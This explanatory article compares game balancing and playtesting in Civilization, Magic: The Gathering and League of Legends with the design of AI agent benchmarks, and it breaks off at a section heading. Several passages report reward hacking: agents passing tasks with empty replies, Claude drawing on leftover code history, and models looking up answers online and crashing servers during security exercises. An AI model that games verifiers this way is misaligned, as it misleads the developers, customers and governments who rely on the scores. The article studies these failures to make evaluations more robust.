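# Using game balance and playtesting methods to build evaluation environments for AI agents

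## Game balance and agent evaluation: the background

Game balancing is the branch of game design concerned with difficulty, fairness and the number of strategies worth playing. Designers adjust a game's rules and numbers, watch people play, and repeat. Agent evaluation, a much younger practice, gives an AI agent a task and scores the result. An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Both practices run into trouble when a player or agent finds a way to win that the designer didn't intend, because a win is then poor evidence of the skill the designer wanted to reward or measure.

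### Terms from game design

Designers disagree on what balance is. Rupp (2025), in *Combining Procedural Content Generation and Heuristic Simulations for Automated Game Balancing*, cites a survey that concluded no two authors understand the word in exactly the same way. For competitive games, Rupp takes equal win rates as the sign of balance, and adds that players need meaningful decisions and more than one workable way to win. The board game Catan, in which players collect and trade resources to build settlements, meets the last condition because it offers several ways to earn victory points.

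The game designer David Sirlin, in *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 1*, divides balance into two ideas. The first is that players have many viable options during play. The second is fairness, meaning that players of equal skill should have roughly equal chances even when they start with different characters or resources. Sirlin imagines a shooting game with eight weapons on the map, two of them much better than most of the others. That game may well be balanced, since everyone can compete for the good weapons and some of the weak ones may beat the strong ones. A fighting game whose eight characters differ in strength by the same amounts is not balanced, because players commit to a character before the match begins.

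Playtesting means having people or programs play an unfinished game to find faults in its rules, difficulty or clarity. Rupp, for example, had people play game levels before and after an algorithm rebalanced them, and in most scenarios the players perceived the rebalanced version as more balanced. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) reported that manual testing was still the most common method in the industry. Programs can now do part of the work, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated and human testers can expose different defects.

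An exploit is a way to win or score that the designer did not intend and would not count as success. In the role-playing game Morrowind, a skill improves each time the player uses it, so some players ran into a wall for hours to raise their athletic skill. A degenerate strategy is a legal strategy so strong or so repetitive that it makes most other choices pointless, such as winning every bout of a fighting game by repeating one move. In *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play*, Salen and Zimmerman explain that this is not cheating because the player takes advantage of weaknesses in the rules while obeying them, rather than secretly violating them.

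The metagame is the mix of strategies that players use and how each fares against the others. In the strategy game Command and Conquer, some players began to build a group of tanks very early and destroy the opponent's base before any defence was ready. This "tank rush" spoiled many matches, but other players then worked out defences, which left the game with more strategies than before. When players can't find a defence, the designer may introduce a nerf, a change that weakens a strategy, card or character judged too strong.

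### Three kinds of fault

An unwelcome win can come from a software bug, from rules that permit something nobody planned, or from a legal strategy that is too strong. The Civilization series, in which players build an empire over thousands of years, has clear examples of the last two.

A software bug makes a program do something other than what its designers specified. Butt and colleagues mention one in the online battle game League of Legends that let players kill any enemy, including high-level bosses, with a single attack. Once programmers correct the code, the problem is solved.

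Rules can also allow an unintended gain even when the program runs exactly as specified. *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a Game Developer column by the Civilization designer Soren Johnson, describes an example from Civilization 3. Chopping down a forest gave the nearest city ten units of production, and later in the game players could replant forests. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they gave endless production to anyone willing to keep planting and felling trees on every tile of their empire.

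A strategy can be too strong without such a loophole. Founding cities is a normal part of Civilization, but the early games rewarded players for founding far too many. Every city worked its home tile for free, so a city with 2 citizens worked 3 tiles and a city with 20 citizens worked 21. An empire of 100 citizens worked 150 tiles if they were spread over fifty small cities, but only 105 if they lived in five large ones. Players called this strategy "infinite city sleaze". It made the hardest difficulty levels easy and the game tedious. Civilization 4 nerfed it by adding a maintenance cost for each city that rises with the number of cities.

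Butt and colleagues include poor balance among their 63 categories of game bugs, reasoning that an unbalanced game departs from what its design led people to expect. That is reasonable for a catalogue of player complaints, but separating bugs, loopholes and overly strong strategies is useful for repair. A bug needs new code, a loophole needs a new rule, and an overly strong strategy often needs only a different number.

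People can disagree about whether a strategy exploits a fault in a game or is simply good play. When people discovered they could beat Pac-Man by memorising patterns of movement, some players thought this violated the spirit of the game. Others, as Salen and Zimmerman report, considered it a better and more demanding way to play. They disagreed about what the game was supposed to test, and nobody could settle that by looking at the code or the score.

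### The parts of an agent evaluation

Older tests of language models mostly checked answers to questions. An agentic evaluation lets the model act, often for many steps, and then checks the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

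A task is a single job with defined inputs and success criteria. The evaluation environment consists of the task, the simulated or real setting where the agent works on it, and the rule that scores the result. The verifier, which Anthropic calls a "grader", checks whether the agent did the task; it may be a test suite, a script, or another model. The agent harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, stores its memory, and carries out its actions. The evaluation pipeline is all the code that sets up tasks, runs the agent, and computes its score.

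A model cannot act without a harness, so every score measures the model and the harness together. A poorly designed harness can make a capable model look weak.

### One coding task from instruction to score

Anthropic outlines a small coding task to show how the parts fit together. A website has a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password field, and the agent's instruction is to fix it.

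The pipeline prepares a clean copy of the website's code, so that nothing from earlier attempts remains. The harness gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model calls a tool to read the files that handle logins, and the harness returns them. The model then proposes an edit, the harness applies it, and the exchange continues until the agent stops. The verifier then runs two tests, one for whether the site rejects an empty password and one for whether it rejects a missing value. The agent passes if both tests succeed.

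Because a model's output varies from run to run, the pipeline usually repeats the task, and the way it combines the attempts affects what the score means. If an agent succeeds on 75% of independent attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.25³) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (0.75³). Either number may be the right one to report, but they support very different claims about reliability.

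Tests can also pass a patch that is wrong. Both tests in this example check that the site refuses a login, so a patch that refused every login, even with the correct password, would pass both. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, guards against this by also checking that tests that passed before the patch still pass. Its tests still miss some wrong patches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct patch.

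Agents can also come across the answer to a task. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tasks by examining the record of code changes left by previous attempts. The US standards institute, NIST, calls this kind of leak "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", in which an agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score by exploiting the environment or the verifier instead of doing the task. They measure it with a hack rate, which may be the share of tasks, or of attack attempts, in which an agent gets full marks without doing the work.

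A verifier can pass a wrong answer even when no agent is looking for a weakness in it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that checks answers to a question about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so consistent results don't show that a verifier is correct.

Wrong fails are the opposite error. Anthropic's sketch includes an optional check that the website's security log contains an entry for the blocked login. If the instruction never mentions the log, an agent can fix the security hole correctly and still fail. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a similar risk that a task would ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. The effect on scores can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored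 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Among other faults, the verifier had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Since both changed at once, the figures do not show how much of the gain came from the verifier alone.

Zhu and colleagues classify these errors by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluation is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the verifier reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The refuse-everyone patch and the rejected "96.12" both violate outcome validity.

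Zhu and colleagues give τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers, as an example of a failure of task validity. Some requests in its airline section are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that looked up no bookings and returned nothing also passed these tasks. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Such an agent is a restricted player, one denied an ability in order to measure how much it can win without it. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

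### The common structure and the main difference

In both games and evaluations, a designer writes rules and a score, and a player or agent looks for the easiest way to raise the score. The Civilization team used the saying "water finds a crack" to mean that players would find any hole in the design and exploit it repeatedly. Johnson adds that designers often do not understand their own games until thousands of people have played them and shared what they learned.

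Evaluation designers have some reason to expect worse problems than game designers face. Most games offer a limited set of moves, but an agent that can write and run code can act far more flexibly, which NIST points to as a source of many new unintended solutions.

The three kinds of fault also partly carry over. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, had a plain bug that left the correct answers in memory, where an agent's program could reach them. The empty replies in τ-bench exploited a scoring rule that worked as written. The comparison becomes difficult with the legal but overly strong strategy, because games and evaluations exist for different purposes.

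A designer tunes a game so that play is enjoyable and varied. According to the textbook chapter *Game Balancing*, in Fundamentals of Game Design, a game should be neither too easy nor too hard, and it should feel fair. Sirlin writes in *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2* that the worst thing a competitive game can contain is a dominant move, one strictly better than any other, because it leaves players with less strategy. An evaluator tunes an environment so that its scores support a claim about ability. Suppose a coding agent fixes a security hole in a login system by making small changes and testing each one. This would make a dreadful game, but if the finished program is correct and the claim is only that the agent can repair such holes, the pass is fair. Anthropic accordingly advises evaluators, in most cases, to grade what an agent produces and not to prescribe how it gets there.

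If the claim had been that the agent can diagnose a fault at the first attempt, the same run should have failed. Whether a dull strategy is a fault depends on the claim, so evaluators should write the claim down before they see any results. Anthropic gives an awkward example, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It used the loophole to get the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen, but the verifier marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, though an airline might not consider it a better solution.

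Because games serve a different purpose, they can also keep exploits that would ruin a measurement. In Super Mario Bros., a player can collect endless extra lives by bouncing a turtle shell against a staircase, a trick the designers included deliberately to reward dexterity. That trick would make lives a poor measure of progress in an evaluation. Game designers also want players of equal skill to get even results from different starting positions. Evaluators are usually trying to tell models apart, so a benchmark on which every model scored the same would not help them.

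This has become urgent in late 2026 because agents can now find exploits that nobody asked them to find. In December 2025, NIST reported that models had searched the internet for answers to security exercises and crashed servers they were supposed to break into. Luo and colleagues describe how evaluators now place GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest current models, in unfamiliar games without instructions, where the models must work out the rules and the goal. An agent that can do this is probably also good at figuring out how a verifier works. Developers consult evaluation scores when deciding what to release, customers when deciding whether to switch models, and governments when making policy, so wrongly passing a model can do harm well beyond the benchmark.

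## How Magic: The Gathering tests cards and bans the ones it missed

Magic: The Gathering is a card game in which players build decks from cards they own and usually win by reducing the opponent's life total to zero. They use a resource called mana to play cards, and a deck may normally contain up to four copies of a card. The publisher, Wizards of the Coast, releases several sets of new cards a year. Each new card can combine with thousands of older ones, and Wizards can't change the copies people already own. Staff therefore play with new cards for months before release, and the company bans cards from tournaments when that testing has missed a problem.

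Tournament formats differ in the cards they allow. Standard allows only sets from the last few years, Modern allows sets from 2003 onward, and Vintage allows nearly every card.

### From first draft to finished card

A set takes about two years to make, according to MTG Wiki, and the designers finish it six to eight months before it goes on sale. The Vision Design team works out the themes and new mechanics, Set Design builds the full set, and Play Design tunes it for competitive play. Editing and production follow. These stages overlap, so a card's text can change late. Once the cards have gone to the printer, a ban is often the only way to deal with a problem card.

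The team holds its first playtest as soon as it has drafted the common cards and some of the uncommon ones. Wizards of the Coast assigns each tester certain colours (Magic cards come in five, each with its own strengths) because testers who chose for themselves played too much black and red. Evaluators can easily do the same by assigning tasks to the people they invite to attack a benchmark. If those people choose their own tasks, some tasks will probably get no attention.

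Staff also play in the Future Future League, an internal league where they build tournament decks from unreleased sets. Wizards of the Coast's *Playtest Cards* (2016) mentions that testers sometimes handwrite a new card on a blank to try it quickly. MTGGoldfish's *Future Future League Failures and Fixes* describes a group that met a couple of times a week and a smaller team that spent more time on testing. In 2017 Wizards introduced the Play Design team, which Card Kingdom's *Making Magic with Melissa DeTora* describes as a mix of experienced game designers and professional players.

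Bryan Hawley led that team in 2019. He explains in *Play Design Lessons Learned* that its members playtest cards, decide how strong each one should be, and redesign the ones that play badly. This lets them fix a fault as soon as they find it, but the cards keep changing while they test them.

The process does catch problems. An early version of Amped Raptor, a card in the 2024 set Modern Horizons 3, led testers to a deck whose turns took far too long. Several small changes failed to fix this, so the designers redesigned the card. Players rarely hear about such cases, so the famous failures are a poor guide to how often testing works.

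### Skullclamp (2004)

Skullclamp is a piece of equipment, a card that a player attaches to a creature. It adds 1 to the creature's power, the damage it deals, and subtracts 1 from its toughness, the damage needed to kill it. When the creature dies, Skullclamp's owner draws two cards. The owner spends one mana to play Skullclamp and one more each time they attach it.

The lower toughness helps the player, though it looks like a drawback. A creature with a toughness of 1 dies as soon as it is equipped with Skullclamp, so the player can spend one mana to exchange a small creature for two new cards, then repeat this with the next creature. A writer at Star City Games thought Wizards would probably not have had to ban a version that left toughness alone, while Hipsters of the Coast's *Cursed Times* (2019) describes the card as too powerful even without the penalty.

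Aaron Forsythe of Wizards published an account of the mistake on 4 June 2004. According to the summary in Card Kingdom's *On This Date in Magic History*, Skullclamp began as a weak card that cost three mana to play and two to attach, with no effect on power or toughness. Late in development, the team decided to strengthen the set's equipment and gave Skullclamp its final form. About a month of testing remained, but nobody thought to test the new version.

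In a passage that Star City Games reproduces, Forsythe explained that Wizards staff often sent a memo when a change would affect tournament testing, urging colleagues to try the new version. This depended on somebody recognising that the change was important, and nobody sent a memo about Skullclamp.

A year later the designers repeated the mistake with another piece of equipment, Umezawa's Jitte. Editors found very late that one of its abilities didn't work under the rules, so a replacement was chosen at an emergency meeting, and nobody playtested it. One of the designers later explained that the card had been unplayable for months, and that people who have dismissed a card find it hard to take it seriously again. By this account, the same thing had happened with Skullclamp.

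Evaluators should therefore automate retesting. For each task, they can store a correct solution, several wrong ones and an empty reply, and run them all through the verifier after every edit. This takes minutes, whereas a card designer has to find people to play more games. These checks only catch exploits that somebody has already thought of, so after a change to the scoring rule, someone should also try again to break the task, preferably someone who has not already decided it is safe.

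### Oko, Thief of Crowns (2019)

Oko is a planeswalker, a card that stays on the table and lets its owner use one of its abilities each turn. Opponents can remove a planeswalker by attacking it. Playing Oko takes three mana, which is low for a planeswalker. One ability makes a Food token, which its owner can later trade for life points. Another ability turns any creature or artifact into an Elk with 3 power, 3 toughness and no special abilities.

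The Elk ability can turn a player's own Food token into a useful creature, or the opponent's best creature into a mediocre one. An opponent who has spent six mana on a powerful creature may lose everything that made it worth that mana, while Oko's owner spends no mana to use the ability. Using it also makes Oko harder to remove. Oko came out in October 2019, and Wizards banned it from Standard on 18 November.

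Hawley gives several reasons for the mistake. Play Design was also reworking the deck built around Food and moving other planeswalkers to different mana costs. Earlier versions of Oko relied mostly on a much broader ability to steal the opponent's cards, which was even less fun to play against. During what Hawley calls "a slew of late redesigns", the team lost sight of how powerful the card had become.

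Hawley says the team underestimated how many kinds of card Oko could make worthless. Hawley's account does not confirm the story, often repeated by players, that testers used the Elk ability mainly on their own cards, as its designers intended, and so never saw how badly it hurt an opponent. The team could have made the same mistake even if testers had aimed the ability at opponents many times. Hawley also does not say that the final version went untested. So Oko is weaker evidence for retesting than Skullclamp, but it does illustrate how repeated changes can leave a team relying on an outdated judgement.

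Hawley also says the team was wrong to rely on players being able to attack planeswalkers, because that defence works less reliably against one that arrives as early as Oko. Since then, designers considering a planeswalker that can be played early have been supposed to ask what it would push out of the game if it proved strong. For any shortcut they decide to tolerate, evaluators could similarly ask which abilities the task would stop measuring if every agent used it.

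Because designers can't predict the metagame exactly, they include cards meant to counter strategies that might become too strong. Hawley reports that one of these, Veil of Summer, was so powerful that it became a problem itself.

### Nadu, Winged Wisdom (2024)

For nearly all of its development, Nadu was a flying creature that let its owner play many kinds of card at unusual times, such as during the opponent's turn. It also gave its owner a card whenever an opponent targeted one of the owner's cards with a spell or ability. Testers played this version and considered it a useful supporting card.

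Michael Majors, the lead designer of Modern Horizons 3, explained in Wizards of the Coast's *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern* that people from various departments made their usual last checks after playtesting ended. Some worried about how the card's first ability would work in Commander, a popular casual format, so Majors removed it. That left the card with no obvious audience, and he rewrote the remaining text to give Commander players something to build a deck around.

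The new text let each of a player's creatures produce a card twice a turn when targeted, even if that player did the targeting. Shuko, an old equipment card, takes no mana to attach, and attaching it counts as targeting. A player with Nadu and Shuko could move the equipment from creature to creature and take two cards for each creature, often until they had drawn the whole deck.

Majors missed this, and so did the last colleagues to review the card. "We didn't playtest with Nadu's final iteration," Majors wrote, because the set was too far along. Designers changed both Nadu and Skullclamp after their last serious tests, but Skullclamp's developers still had a month to play with the card, while Nadu's reviewers could only read it.

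Players spotted the combination during the preview season, before they could buy the card. Their first decks were clumsy. Professionals preparing for the Pro Tour tournament then had a strong reason to find the best version. They cut a weak card that earlier decks had used to finish the game and replaced it with a complicated loop that gave effectively unlimited mana. The deck won the tournament, with a 59% match win rate. It then did worse online, partly because players couldn't complete the loop before the game's timer ran out.

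An exploit that fails under a short time limit may succeed under a longer one, so evaluators should test a task under the most generous conditions they intend to allow, including the best agent harness available.

Majors concluded that reviewers need time to affect the result, and that designers should choose something familiar when nobody can work out what a card will do. An evaluation team could apply this by setting a date after which it may restore an earlier tested version of a task or remove the task, but may not add a new task or rewrite a scoring rule.

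### Testers' hours and players' hours

In a 2004 article quoted by Star City Games, Forsythe put the ratio of players to testers at "several million to under 20". Wizards doesn't appear to have published how many hours its testers play, so the following figures are based on assumptions.

Suppose 20 people each test a set for 20 hours a week over 26 weeks, a total of 10,400 hours, which is probably generous. If one million people then play for three hours each in the first three days after release, they play for 3 million hours, almost 290 times as many. If their play is spread evenly over those days, they pass the testers' total in about 15 minutes. With 100,000 players, it would take two and a half hours.

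The number of combinations makes the problem harder. If a set of 250 cards joins a pool of 2,000, there are 500,000 pairs of a new card and an old one, plus about 31,000 pairs of new cards. With 10,400 hours, the testers have a little over a minute for each pair. In a format with 20,000 older cards, they have about seven seconds per pair, and many of the strongest decks depend on three or more cards working together.

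If players come across a combination and recognise it as powerful once every 50,000 hours on average, the testers have about a 19% chance of finding it (1 − e^(−10,400/50,000)). The public should find it about 60 times in the first three days, and a single online post can tell everyone else. Rare combinations therefore tend to surface after release even when the testers are competent.

Skilled testers don't try cards at random, and an hour of their play is worth more than an hour of casual play. Scale also doesn't excuse every failure. The final version of Nadu was never playtested, and members of the public found its main combination by reading the card. Amalia Benavides Aguirre, a card from a 2023 set, is a better example of the problem of scale. With one particular partner card and a source of life points, it set off a long chain of effects. Players then found ways to keep the partner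 alive, so the chain never ended and the game was a draw. In its ban announcement of August 2024, Wizards of the Coast (2024) acknowledged that its testers had not caught this.

Testers also need a reason to look for the worst outcome. Wizards' staff were trying to make a whole set enjoyable, while players at the Pro Tour only had to win. A team with other priorities can overlook a lot. According to an admission reproduced by Star City Games, the testers had built decks around madness, a mechanic that rewards players for discarding cards, without including Wonder, a card that helps its owner while it is in the discard pile.

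An evaluation team can hire people solely to break its tasks and pay them for each confirmed exploit. It needs other people to attempt the tasks honestly, to check that the instructions are clear and the tasks are possible. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, used human players partly for these checks. Honest testers have little reason to check whether an empty reply would pass.

### What bans achieve and what they cost

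A Star City Games writer discussing Skullclamp in 2004 pointed out that different people designed the cards and decided on bans. Wizards published the ban decisions through its tournament organisation, the DCI. The separation seems less strict now, since Majors wrote the public explanation for banning a card from a set Majors had led. Some separation would still be sensible in an evaluation, because whoever wrote a task may be slow to accept that it is broken.

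Wizards of the Coast draws on tournament results, online play and judgements about whether a format is enjoyable when deciding what to ban. In August 2024 it reported that one Vampire deck had made up more than 30% of the field during a season of qualifying tournaments for Pioneer, another format. It banned Sorin, Imperious Bloodlord, which let players put a powerful Vampire into play much earlier than they normally could. Sorin had been legal for years without causing trouble, until Wizards printed a Vampire strong enough to make that ability a problem. Similarly, an evaluation task whose answer is on the internet may work well until agents gain access to a search tool.

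A ban may also reveal another problem. Skullclamp was at its strongest in Affinity, a deck that plays many artifacts to reduce the mana some of its cards require. Face to Face Games' *Ancestral Memories* reports that removing Skullclamp did little to weaken the deck. In early 2005 Wizards banned eight more cards, including six lands, to stop it. Evaluators who fix one exploit should likewise rerun their attacks before announcing that a task is safe.

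Wizards can sometimes use a milder remedy than a ban. In Vintage, it can restrict a card to one copy per deck. On Magic Arena, its online game, it can weaken a card by changing its text, as it did with three cards from Modern Horizons 3. In one casual Arena format, it also matched players who used Nadu against opponents with stronger decks. Wizards can announce a rule change for a paper card, but the text printed on existing copies will then be wrong.

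Players lose money and time to bans, since a card they bought for a tournament deck may become useless in tournaments. When Wizards of the Coast banned Stoneforge Mystic from Standard in 2011, shops were selling a ready-made deck that contained it. According to the company's *Standard Bannings Explained*, people could keep playing that exact deck, but anyone who changed it had to remove the banned card.

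Delaying a ban also does harm. Skullclamp went on sale on 6 February 2004, and Wizards took no action at its next scheduled announcement on 1 March. It banned the card on 1 June, the first Standard ban since 1999. By then, according to Face to Face Games, it was not unusual for all eight finalists at a tournament to play the maximum of four copies.

Twenty years later, the announcement schedule caused problems again. Wizards of the Coast had scheduled an announcement for 24 June 2024, the week of the Pro Tour, but had promised not to change Modern just before the event. The next announcement was due on 26 August. Wizards admitted that Modern was fairly stagnant for about a month and a half between those dates, because players expected a ban but knew that Nadu still gave them the best chance of winning. It moved later announcements to fit the tournament seasons.

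In 2024, the company's policy was to consider Standard bans only once a year, barring an emergency, so that people could buy cards with more confidence. In 2025, it banned seven Standard cards on 30 June and three more on 10 November, including Vivi Ornitier, a card from a set based on the Final Fantasy video games.

### Withdrawing a task from a benchmark

An evaluation team can decide before launch who may withdraw a task, what evidence they need and when to review the results. It can also keep tested replacements ready. Without such a plan, the team will make these decisions after developers have published their scores, when some developers will have an interest in the outcome.

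Removing a task from a benchmark does more damage than banning a card from a game. When Wizards banned Nadu, the Pro Tour result stood, and players built new decks for the next event. But people use benchmark scores to compare this year's models with last year's, and removing a task changes what the scores mean.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and ten turn out to be exploitable. Model A passed 60 tasks, including all ten of those, and Model B passed 57, including three of them. Without the faulty tasks, A has 50 passes out of 90 (56%) and B has 54 (60%), so B is ahead. The team can make this correction only if it has kept each model's result on every task. If it has only the totals, it must run the old models again, and their developers may no longer offer them. Replacing the ten tasks with new ones would require new runs in any case.

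Evaluators should therefore number each version of a benchmark, store the results for each task, and publish old and corrected scores side by side for a while. If too many tasks are faulty, the benchmark may have to be dropped, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

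## How League of Legends sets balance limits by player skill

In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Before a match, the teams ban some characters, called champions, and each player picks one of the rest. Riot Games, which makes the game, can change any champion with a software update, or patch, whereas Wizards of the Coast can't alter a card after printing it. Riot usually releases a patch every two weeks. The game had 148 champions by mid-2020, so Riot needed a consistent way to decide which ones to change.

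Riot Games published its rules for balancing League of Legends in May 2019 on */dev*, its developers' blog. Until then, designers had roughly followed a guideline of balancing for better players but often made exceptions. Riot wanted the rules to help players understand why it changed a champion and to leave less room for designers' personal biases.

### The limits for each group

The balance rules divide players into four groups. Average players are those below the top 10% in ranked matches. Skilled players are in the top 10% but below the very best, who form the Elite group. Professional players compete in the leading leagues.

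For Average and Skilled players, Riot looks mainly at win rates. It also treats frequent bans as evidence that a champion is too strong, so a champion banned more often than average (about 7% in 2019) has to meet a stricter win-rate limit. For professionals, Riot uses "presence", the share of matches in which teams pick or ban the champion.

| Group | Too strong, May 2019 | Too strong, after the 2020 revisions | Too weak |
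|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Win rate above 54.5%, falling to 52.5% at five times the average ban rate | Win rate above 54%, falling to 52.5% | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | Win rate above 54%, falling to 52% | Win rate above 53.5%, falling to 52% | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | Ban rate above 45% | Ban rate above 50%, or win rate above 54%, falling to 52.5% | Presence below 5%, later 7.5% |
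| Professional | Presence above 90% in one patch, or 80% in consecutive patches | Presence above 95%, or 85% over two patches (90% and 80% for major international tournaments) | Presence below 5% |

The revised limits were still in use in 2023, according to EarlyGame's *Dev Reveals Thought Process Behind Pro-Skewed Balance Changes Ahead of Worlds 2023* (2023), although the ranks in each group had changed.

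Riot weakens, or "nerfs", a champion that is too strong in any one of the four groups, but strengthens, or "buffs", a champion only if it is too weak in all four. A champion that is too strong in one group makes the game unfair for those players, while a champion that is weak in professional play may still be a good choice for beginners. Amumu, for example, typically does well among Average players and rarely appears in professional matches, and Riot accepts this.

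In 2020, Riot Games said it had tightened the limits for Average and Skilled players because it had been buffing champions more often than nerfing them. Dot Esports' *Riot adjusting framework for how champions are considered overpowered* gives the example of Diana, a champion whose 53.7% win rate and 23% ban rate crossed the new limit but not the old one.

The Elite rule needed a larger change. When Riot looked only at bans by the top 0.1% of players, it mostly found champions that were already too strong in professional play. It wanted to use win rates as well, but such a small group didn't play enough matches, so Riot widened the group to the top 0.5%.

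Professional matches are scarcer still, and Riot Games has at most about 200 per patch. A champion that appears in half of them plays 100 games, and chance typically moves a win rate over that many games by about five percentage points. Riot would struggle to tell a fair champion from one with a true win rate of 54%, so it relies on professionals' picks and bans. Evaluators who run an agent 100 times on a task face the same margin of error.

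The limits identify champions that need attention, but designers still have to work out what is wrong and how to fix it. Riot exempts new champions for about a month because players are still learning to play with and against them.

### Why one win rate misleads

Suppose Average players play 90% of a champion's games and win 48% of them, while better players play the other 10% and win 58%. The champion's overall win rate is 49%. A designer who saw only that number might buff a champion that is already far too strong among the better players.

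A champion can also be too strong only among less skilled players. For Wild Rift, the mobile version of the game, Riot Games gives the example of Master Yi winning 56% of games among Average players but less than half among Skilled and Elite players. Riot says it would probably weaken the champion, even though experts have learned to cope with it.

Players don't choose champions at random, which also biases win rates. Riot Games reports that a player's win rate with even an easy champion is likely to rise by about 4% over the first 15 or so games. A champion with devoted players may therefore look stronger than it would if typical players used it, while a new champion looks weaker than it is.

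In Mein-MMO's *A myth about champion balance that many believe is false*, Riot's lead gameplay designer, Matthew Leung-Harrison, argues that devoted players affect the statistics less than people think. They make up about 15% of the players of Yasuo, a champion known for having many of them. But 30–40% of the people who play a given champion in ranked matches have played it 15 times or fewer, which pulls the average back down.

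Riot ignores the effect of practice when it chooses which champions to nerf, because it doesn't want to punish people for learning a champion well. It expects that if a champion is too strong when experts play it, Elite players will ban it or professionals will pick it.

An evaluation task's pass rate has a similar weakness. If 60% of models pass, the task may be fairly easy, or most of the models tested may have been strong. Evaluators need to separate the task's difficulty from the ability of the models that attempted it.

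### Item response theory

Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, does this by estimating both at once. An "item" is a single question or task. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point.

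For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a weak model with θ = −1 has an exponential of exp(1.5), or about 4.48, so its chance of success is 1/5.48, or 18%. For a strong model with θ = 1, the exponential is about 0.22 and the chance is 82%. An evaluator therefore learns something about a model's ability by seeing it pass this item.

Evaluators don't know the models' abilities or the items' difficulties and discriminations in advance, so they estimate them from a table of which models passed which items. A computer searches for the values that make those results most likely. A hard item can then get a high difficulty estimate even if many models passed it because mostly strong models attempted it.

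The same formula shows what different faults might look like:

| Item | a | b | Pass rate at θ = −1 | Pass rate at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.5 | 0 | 18% | 82% |
| Nearly everyone passes | 1.5 | −5 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Ability barely matters | 0.1 | 0 | 48% | 52% |
| Stronger models fail more often | −1.5 | 0 | 82% | 18% |

An item that nearly every model passes may be easy, or it may contain an exploit that all of them use. If a model's ability barely affects whether it passes, the verifier may be rewarding something unrelated to the task, as τ-bench did when it passed agents that returned nothing. If stronger models fail more often, the likely cause is a wrong answer key. Many versions of the theory allow only positive values of a, so they tend to give such an item a value close to zero.

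A simpler check is to correlate models' results on one item with their scores on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. One question had a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. On those questions, some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, these correlations should never be negative if a benchmark measures a single ability. An item with a negative correlation is therefore more likely to be invalid.

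Evaluators could publish limits in advance, as Riot does. They might promise to review any task with a negative correlation, and any task that the weakest group of models passes more than 90% of the time. Riot's "any group" rule would also be useful, because a suspicious result among weak models is a good reason to inspect a task even if the overall pass rate looks normal.

### Finding wrong answers in existing benchmarks

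In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested this approach on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. For each question, they compared how well two curves fitted the models' answers, one in which a sufficiently strong model would always choose the official answer and one in which it never would. If the second curve fitted better, the official answer was probably wrong.

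Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 questions with the strongest signal had a wrong official answer. In one, the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge most of the official answers because checking about 20,000 questions by hand was impractical. The 95% figure is less certain as a result, since GPT-5.4 may share the other models' mistakes.

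Land and Bikel also used the faulty questions to investigate Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong official answers they detected on preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have seen the benchmarks' answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not determine which from the responses alone.

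This method needs results from many models. With all 114 models, 98 of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong answers, but this fell to 90 with 29 models and 71 with seven. Agent evaluations are expensive to run, so they often have much less data. Stanford AIMS Lab's public set of results from *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, covers 117 levels but only five test subjects. Another 66 levels are missing because no evaluated model reached them.

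Publishing results for every item would let outside researchers pool them and repeat the analysis as stronger models arrive, which they can't do with totals alone. Land and Bikel released their models' answers for this purpose.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

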